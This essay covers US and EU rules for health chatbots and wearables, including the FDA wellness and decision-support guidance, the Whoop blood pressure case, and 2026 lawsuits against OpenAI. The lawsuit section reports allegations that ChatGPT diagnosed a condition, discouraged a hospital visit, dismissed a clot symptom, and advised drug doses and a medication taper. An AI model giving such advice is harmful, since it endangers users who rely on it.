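Unless the law requires more, a company can decide which of its chatbot's answers a clinician checks. In the US, the legal minimum depends mainly on whether the product is a medical device. Device makers often have to give the FDA evidence before selling a device, and have to report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. For other products, the main controls are consumer law and the threat of a lawsuit.

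### Intended use

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016, Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from this definition, as long as the software is unrelated to disease.

The FDA infers a company's intent from its statements, the product's design and how it sells the product, so the agency doesn't have to find out what executives privately had in mind. Two wristbands with the same optical sensor can therefore have different legal status, for example if only one company advertises its band for detecting atrial fibrillation.

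Whether a product counts as a medical device depends much less on what users ask it than on what the company intended it for. People ask search engines whether a mole is cancerous, but that doesn't make a search engine a medical device. If it did, no company could know before a sale which rules applied to its product. The drawback of relying on intent is that a wrong answer can do the same harm whether or not the company intended the product for medical use.

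### The January 2026 guidance on wellness products

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January, the agency leaves a product alone if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. The guidance also covers sensor estimates of blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and heart-rate variability, under conditions such as these:

| A wellness product may | It falls outside the policy if it |
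|---|---|
| Show blood pressure values that the maker has validated | Claims medical-grade accuracy or replaces an authorised device |
| Show trends and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery | Screens for a disease or refers to a diagnostic threshold |
| Tell users that seeing a professional may be helpful | Names a disease in that notice or calls the reading abnormal |
| Encourage exercise, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure | Guides treatment or prompts a specific clinical action |

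A maker can validate its product's values through its own tests or published research, and the FDA sets no minimum accuracy. The agency cautions that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA's test for low risk is mostly about physical hazards. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could cause injury without specific controls. In an example about workout tracking, the FDA acknowledges that readings may be inaccurate but still treats the software as low risk because it makes no disease claims. This approach is reasonable for a step counter but fits a language model poorly, because the main hazard is then what the model writes about the reading.

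The restrictions on notices could also make advice less useful. A wellness app can tell someone that a medical evaluation may help, but it can't name the condition that the reading suggests. Apple's hypertension alert can name the condition because the FDA cleared it. Telling someone with chest pain to go to an emergency department prompts a specific clinical action, and the guidance has no explicit exception for emergencies. The FDA would be unlikely to pursue a company for that sentence, but a cautious legal department might remove it.

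*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, warns that ambiguities in the policy may make it hard to apply. The last row of the table shows one of them. The FDA lets wellness products mention some chronic diseases in lifestyle claims, but elsewhere it lists references to specific diseases among the features that disqualify a product.

Covington also distinguishes between products that the law excludes from the device definition and products for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules. The difference matters to companies because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without Congress changing the law.

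### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients

A separate exclusion covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, sets out four conditions. To escape the device definition this way, software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
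2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

A chatbot that advises the wearer fails the third condition. The FDA states that software is a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations of this kind. Software that lists possible diagnoses can therefore be a device when it shows the list to a patient, but not when it shows the same list to a doctor. This distinction makes sense if the doctor can recognise a bad recommendation. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, so it does not extend the exclusion to urgent decisions, which leave the doctor little time to check.

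Software that uses wearable data may also fail the first condition. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it counts repeated measurements, such as a stream of readings from a glucose sensor, as a pattern instead. Software that analyses an ECG waveform fails too, even if it only measures heart rate. Yet the FDA's examples of excluded software include a tool that uses a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options to a clinician.

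The agency describes this as a continuum, which could give developers a bad incentive. They might find it legally safer to give a clinician's tool one average than a series of daily values. In the earlier example week, the averages hid the two-day gap and half of the rise in resting heart rate that followed it.

The 2026 version is more permissive about software that gives clinicians a single recommendation. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental shift.

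A product can meet the device definition without needing clearance. The FDA says it will apply its existing policies, including the one on wellness products, to software for patients. Whether a consumer chatbot needs clearance therefore usually depends on whether it stays within the wellness policy.

### The dispute over Whoop's blood pressure estimates

In 2025 Whoop, which makes a screenless fitness band, tested the boundary between wellness products and medical devices. After the wearer calibrates it with an ordinary cuff, its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company argued that the feature helped people understand how their bodies respond to daily life and was not meant to diagnose or treat anything.

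The FDA rejected this argument in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter dated 14 July. It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so providing one was enough to establish a medical purpose. The agency had already regulated other blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels didn't mention diagnosis.

The FDA also cited the feature's design, which showed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and Whoop's website, which advertised "medical-grade" insights. Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh this, and the FDA cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers didn't work. How people use a product can therefore count against its maker, although it doesn't determine the product's regulatory status by itself.

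The FDA also did not accept that the feature was low risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension. A doctor who then measured high blood pressure might attribute it to nerves about the appointment and leave the condition untreated.

Some lawyers thought the FDA had gone too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called its approach aggressive and noted that, less than a month earlier, the US health secretary had said he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* concluded that a product's features can establish its intended use, whatever the company claims.

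Whoop refused to remove its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. Five months later, the new wellness guidance gave a very similar product as an example of low risk, a wrist-worn device that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor, provided the maker has validated the values. The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified".

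The FDA credited both Whoop's changes and its own new guidance but did not list the changes, so other companies can't tell which ones mattered. The agency also did not say that the feature was accurate or that it had never been a device. Whoop says it trained the feature on more than 32,000 nights of sleep and checked the results against clinical readings. A falsely low estimate is as dangerous as it was in 2025, and how often one occurs now depends largely on the company's own testing.

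### A chatbot that grades heart health

The exclusion for clinicians' software clearly doesn't cover the F that ChatGPT gave Fowler, because the user was Fowler, not a clinician, and the data included years of repeated measurements. To avoid the medical-device rules, the grade would therefore have to qualify as wellness. None of the examples in the wellness guidance is a chatbot, so applying the guidance to the grade requires some inference.

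OpenAI can reasonably argue that its health features count as wellness software. The company says they are not for diagnosis or treatment. Mentioning the heart does not by itself disqualify them, because the FDA counts software that tracks workouts to "improve or maintain good cardiovascular health" as wellness.

The Whoop letter supports the opposite view. A letter grade is much like a coloured gauge, and an F is more alarming than an orange band. When Fowler added his medical records, the grade also drew on blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors use to assess the risk of heart disease. An explanation that named a disease or compared a reading with a diagnostic threshold would take the answer further outside the policy.

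But Whoop designed its gauge and showed it to every user, whereas Fowler asked ChatGPT for a grade. OpenAI could argue that it supplied a general tool and that the user chose the medical purpose. The FDA could answer that OpenAI built a health feature and invited people to connect their records. The agency could add that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse to give grades, just as ChatGPT refused to predict when Fowler would die.

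| Product | Probable status under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| An app charts resting heart rate and suggests more sleep | Wellness |
| An app gives every user a fitness grade without naming a disease | Probably wellness |
| An app advertises the same grade as a check for heart disease | Device |
| A general chatbot grades heart health when a user asks | Unsettled |

The last case is especially difficult with a language model because the company doesn't write each answer in advance. One user might get a harmless comment on fitness, while another who asks almost the same question gets a diagnosis. The FDA can review a fixed gauge once, but it would need to test a chatbot on many questions to learn what it does.

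### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its intended purpose, which regulators determine from the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Lifestyle and well-being software is not a device, and general-purpose software does not become one when someone uses it in health care. A company that markets a chatbot only for fitness can therefore argue in the EU, much as it can in the US, that the chatbot is not a medical device.

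Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that qualifies as a device and informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Rule 11 has no exemption like the American one for software that advises clinicians.

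The EU's AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The provider must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. A wellness chatbot isn't high-risk under this rule, but its provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its duties for high-risk devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. The following month, it also proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation that would relax the classification of some software.

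### State laws on AI that poses as a clinician

US states license doctors and nurses, and some have extended those rules to AI. California's section 4999.9, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms in the AI's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from using protected nursing titles, and Nevada passed one that bars companies from presenting AI as capable of providing professional mental health care.

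These laws mainly target false identity. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr. Lee, cardiologist" would very probably break California's law, but one that said it was an AI and then misread an ECG might not. An older California law, section 2052, could apply more broadly because it bans practising medicine without a licence. One issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI is whether a company practises medicine when its chatbot answers a question.

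### The 2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

The most detailed public allegations come from Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf in San Francisco, concerns conversations with GPT-4o, an older model. According to the complaint, Winters typed in his blood pressure readings and uploaded laboratory results and X-rays, but did not use a connected wearable.

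Winters alleges that in June 2025, after he had several dizzy spells, ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly encouraged him to recover in a recliner and discouraged him from going to hospital. Hours before his emergency, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "not something dangerous". On 13 July, he was taken to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs.

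The complaint gives two accounts of how the advice could have hurt him. His doctors attributed the clots to immobility, which suggests that staying in the recliner caused them. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms, in which case the advice may have delayed the diagnosis of a problem he already had. Either account could support a claim, but they require different evidence. OpenAI could note in its defence that emergency staff examined him after a dizzy spell on 8 June and told him he appeared stable.

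Winters also alleges that ChatGPT advised consulting a professional less often as the conversations grew longer. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to prohibit personalised medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. If that is right, the policy is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched less than three months later to answer questions about people's own records and readings.

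One of Winters's claims faces a difficulty because it relies partly on section 4999.9, which took effect almost six months after his emergency. His other claims, including defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed practice of medicine, do not depend on that law.

The Florida man suing OpenAI wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

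The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. That depends on how one counts, because similar claims appear in other suits:

- Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT allegedly recommended doses and combinations of drugs to a user who overdosed.
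- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A man alleges that unlicensed advice about his treatment led to a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

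These claims centre on drugs and mental health treatment, so they would not directly settle who is responsible for misread wearable data. But courts hearing them could decide whether a chatbot counts as a product under liability law and whether its advice can amount to practising medicine. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) advises health care organisations and AI developers to review their safeguards before the law on such claims is settled.

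### How liability might divide

When a wearable, an app, a chatbot and a clinician all contribute to an injury, a court may have to divide responsibility among several parties. The most likely target depends on where the error entered:

| Error | Likely defendant | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports a false heart rate | Device maker | Did the device perform as safely as promised, and did the maker explain its limits? |
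| An app stores two missing days as zeros | Company that wrote the conversion | Would reasonable testing have caught it? |
| The model invents a diagnosis from correct readings | Chatbot developer | Was the design defective or the warning inadequate? |
| A doctor approves the diagnosis without looking at the ECG | Doctor and employer | Would a reasonably careful doctor have looked? |

Under California law, a product's design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters argues that safer designs were feasible because OpenAI could already block other kinds of requests. A developer whose chatbot diagnosed disease from a two-day gap in the data could face a similar argument, since an automatic check for missing data is inexpensive and well understood.

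Access to wearable data could increase a chatbot developer's exposure to legal liability. If a user only types "I feel dizzy", the developer can argue that the chatbot lacked important facts. That argument is weaker if the chatbot had access to a week of abnormal heart rates and its answer did not take them into account. If the device's readings were accurate and another company's model misinterpreted them, the device maker also has a defence, but it would be less convincing if the maker had promoted the connection as a source of health insights.

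Having a doctor review the advice doesn't automatically shift responsibility from the company to the doctor. If the company didn't give the doctor the ECG or enough time to read it, a court could reasonably hold both responsible. A contract between them may determine who pays the damages, but it doesn't remove the patient's right to sue.

Proving where the error entered may be the hardest part of a lawsuit. A chatbot can give a different answer when someone repeats the question, and the company may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. The injured person would need the original readings, the data the model received, the model's version and its full reply. Most of that evidence is on the companies' servers.

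The EU's new Product Liability Directive may make claims easier to prove in Europe. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. Wellness products that haven't gone through that process don't have this protection.

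### Light regulation, certification and incident reporting

Supporters of light regulation emphasise access to health advice. Whoop argues that wellness features help people make better decisions, and many people who ask a chatbot about their health can't easily see a doctor. Premarket review takes time and money, which would favour large companies and could delay improvements to models that change every few months. Strict rules could also push people towards general chatbots that make no health claims and have fewer safeguards.

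These arguments are persuasive for charts and sleep tips but weaker for a chatbot that assesses whether someone with an irregular pulse needs urgent care, because faster access to a wrong answer may be worse than no answer. Lawsuits can't fully replace regulation, because they come after the injury and someone who never learns that the advice was wrong will not sue.

Under risk-based certification, the amount of testing would depend on what the software does. Software that gives general sleep advice could be sold without review, while software that interprets ECGs or recommends how soon to seek care would first have to pass an independent test. The test would need to include difficult emergencies, missing data and misleading sensor readings as well as ordinary questions. Whether a product needs certification should depend on the answers it gives, since a company could otherwise avoid it by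 adding "for wellness only" to a product that diagnoses disease.

Certification is technically very difficult because no test can cover every reply from a language model. A certificate would also apply to only one version of the chatbot, with particular instructions and data connections, and changing any of these could alter its answers. The FDA already lets some device makers agree in advance on which changes they can make without a new application. A similar arrangement could allow routine updates if the chatbot passed the same safety tests again, though passing would not rule out rare errors.

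Incident reporting requires less of companies before release than premarket review does. US device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. In the EU, the limit is usually 15 days for a serious incident and 10 for a death. The FDA's wellness policy waives both premarket review and the US reporting requirement, so a company that learns its wellness chatbot contributed to a serious injury may have no duty under the device rules to report it.

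Products that face light premarket regulation can still be subject to safety requirements after release. A company could release a low-risk chatbot without approval but still have to give users a way to report harm, keep the relevant wearable readings and chatbot replies, and notify a regulator of serious cases. Privacy rules would have to limit who could see these records.

Reports alone would not show how dangerous a chatbot was. Ten injuries among 10,000 users would be far more worrying than ten among 100 million, and a company with a good reporting system might appear worse than one that made reporting difficult. Regulators would also need usage figures and random samples of answers. Even so, a few detailed reports could reveal a repeated fault, such as an app turning missing readings into zeros, before it hurt many more people.
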